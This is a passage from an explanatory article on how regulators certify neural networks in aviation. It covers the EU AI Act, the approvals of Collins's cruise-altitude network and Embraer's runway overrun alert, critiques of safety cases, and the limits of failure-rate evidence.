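| Functions open to networks | Initially level C and below | No criticality level closed outright | No risk class closed outright |

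The EU's AI Act covers several industries. High-risk systems must have appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data, where appropriate. The Act sets no numerical threshold. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars come under their own sectors' rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents its proposed rules as the aviation version of these requirements.

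### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function is one of the best-documented cases of a regulator accepting evidence about a neural network. The function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. It is at level D because a poor suggestion has only minor consequences and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

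According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the evidence that Collins submitted to the FAA described the network and its intended operating conditions, the origin and preparation of the data, and the training procedure. It also included test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved a method for Collins to show compliance. A Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) said that this took more than a year of direct work with the agency, and that the company had chosen a modest function to test the certification path.

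Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as they like, which they can't do for a pedestrian detector. The successful application is therefore good evidence that the FAA can handle a network in its existing process, but weak evidence that the same approach would work for a network that processes camera images.

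Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System has gone further towards routine use. In December 2025 Brazil's regulator, Anac (2025), issued a special condition covering neural networks and machine learning when it approved the system. EASA approved it for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026. The system continuously calculates landing performance and warns the crew if the aircraft might run off the end of the runway (de Vries, 2026, *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*).

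In both systems, the pilots reduce the need to trust the software. If the landing system misses a danger, the crew can still judge the landing as they would without it. This protection weakens if pilots come to rely on the alerts. EASA (2026) warns that users may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. When a function leaves no time for human judgement, developers need a fallback controller. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, plans to surround its networks with software and hardware that detect faults and switch to a safe mode.

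### Confirmation bias and the limits of process rules

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson raised this objection to safety cases in 2011, and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod illustrates it. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years.

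Defeaters, the doubts a case should address, are meant to counter this bias. Bloomfield and colleagues include personal bias among them and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They also held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because a team that wants approval can choose doubts it knows how to answer. An independent reviewer with access to the raw data is better placed to find the others. There is also no established way to turn a list of answered doubts into a probability, and Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence "very much a research topic".

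Another criticism is that process rules do not measure reliability. A developer can document every dataset and training run and still produce a detector that misses one pedestrian in fifty. The FAA is similarly concerned that the joint standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. It expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the network and to show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover valid inputs.

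The standard's committee replies that its approach is based on performance and sets stricter objectives for functions whose failure is more serious. But in its slides, the committee also describes a deployed network as either correct or incorrect, which is a poor fit for a detector expected to make some errors.

Zhao and colleagues argue that process evidence can be a starting point for measuring a network's failure rate. They divide the network's error rate into three parts. Some errors are unavoidable because even experts disagree about the right answer. Others arise because the chosen design cannot represent the best solution, and the rest because training did not find the best network of that design. Good design and training aim to reduce the last two parts to zero. Evidence of that work gives an assessor some initial confidence that the failure rate is low. The assessor then uses conservative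 Bayesian inference to update that confidence with operating data.

It is hard to decide how much confidence the process justifies. In the road-testing example, lowering the initial confidence from 90% to 50% roughly quadrupled the distance needed, and no standard specifies which figure to use for a well-documented dataset.

Operating data can make up for this uncertainty only when the target is modest. For large aircraft, regulators typically allow a major failure once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one once in 10 million. If a hundred aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, one year without failures could support the first figure, but the second would take a century. The target for catastrophic failures is a hundred times stricter than the second. This is a good reason to keep networks out of levels A and B until stronger evidence is available, even if their documentation is good.
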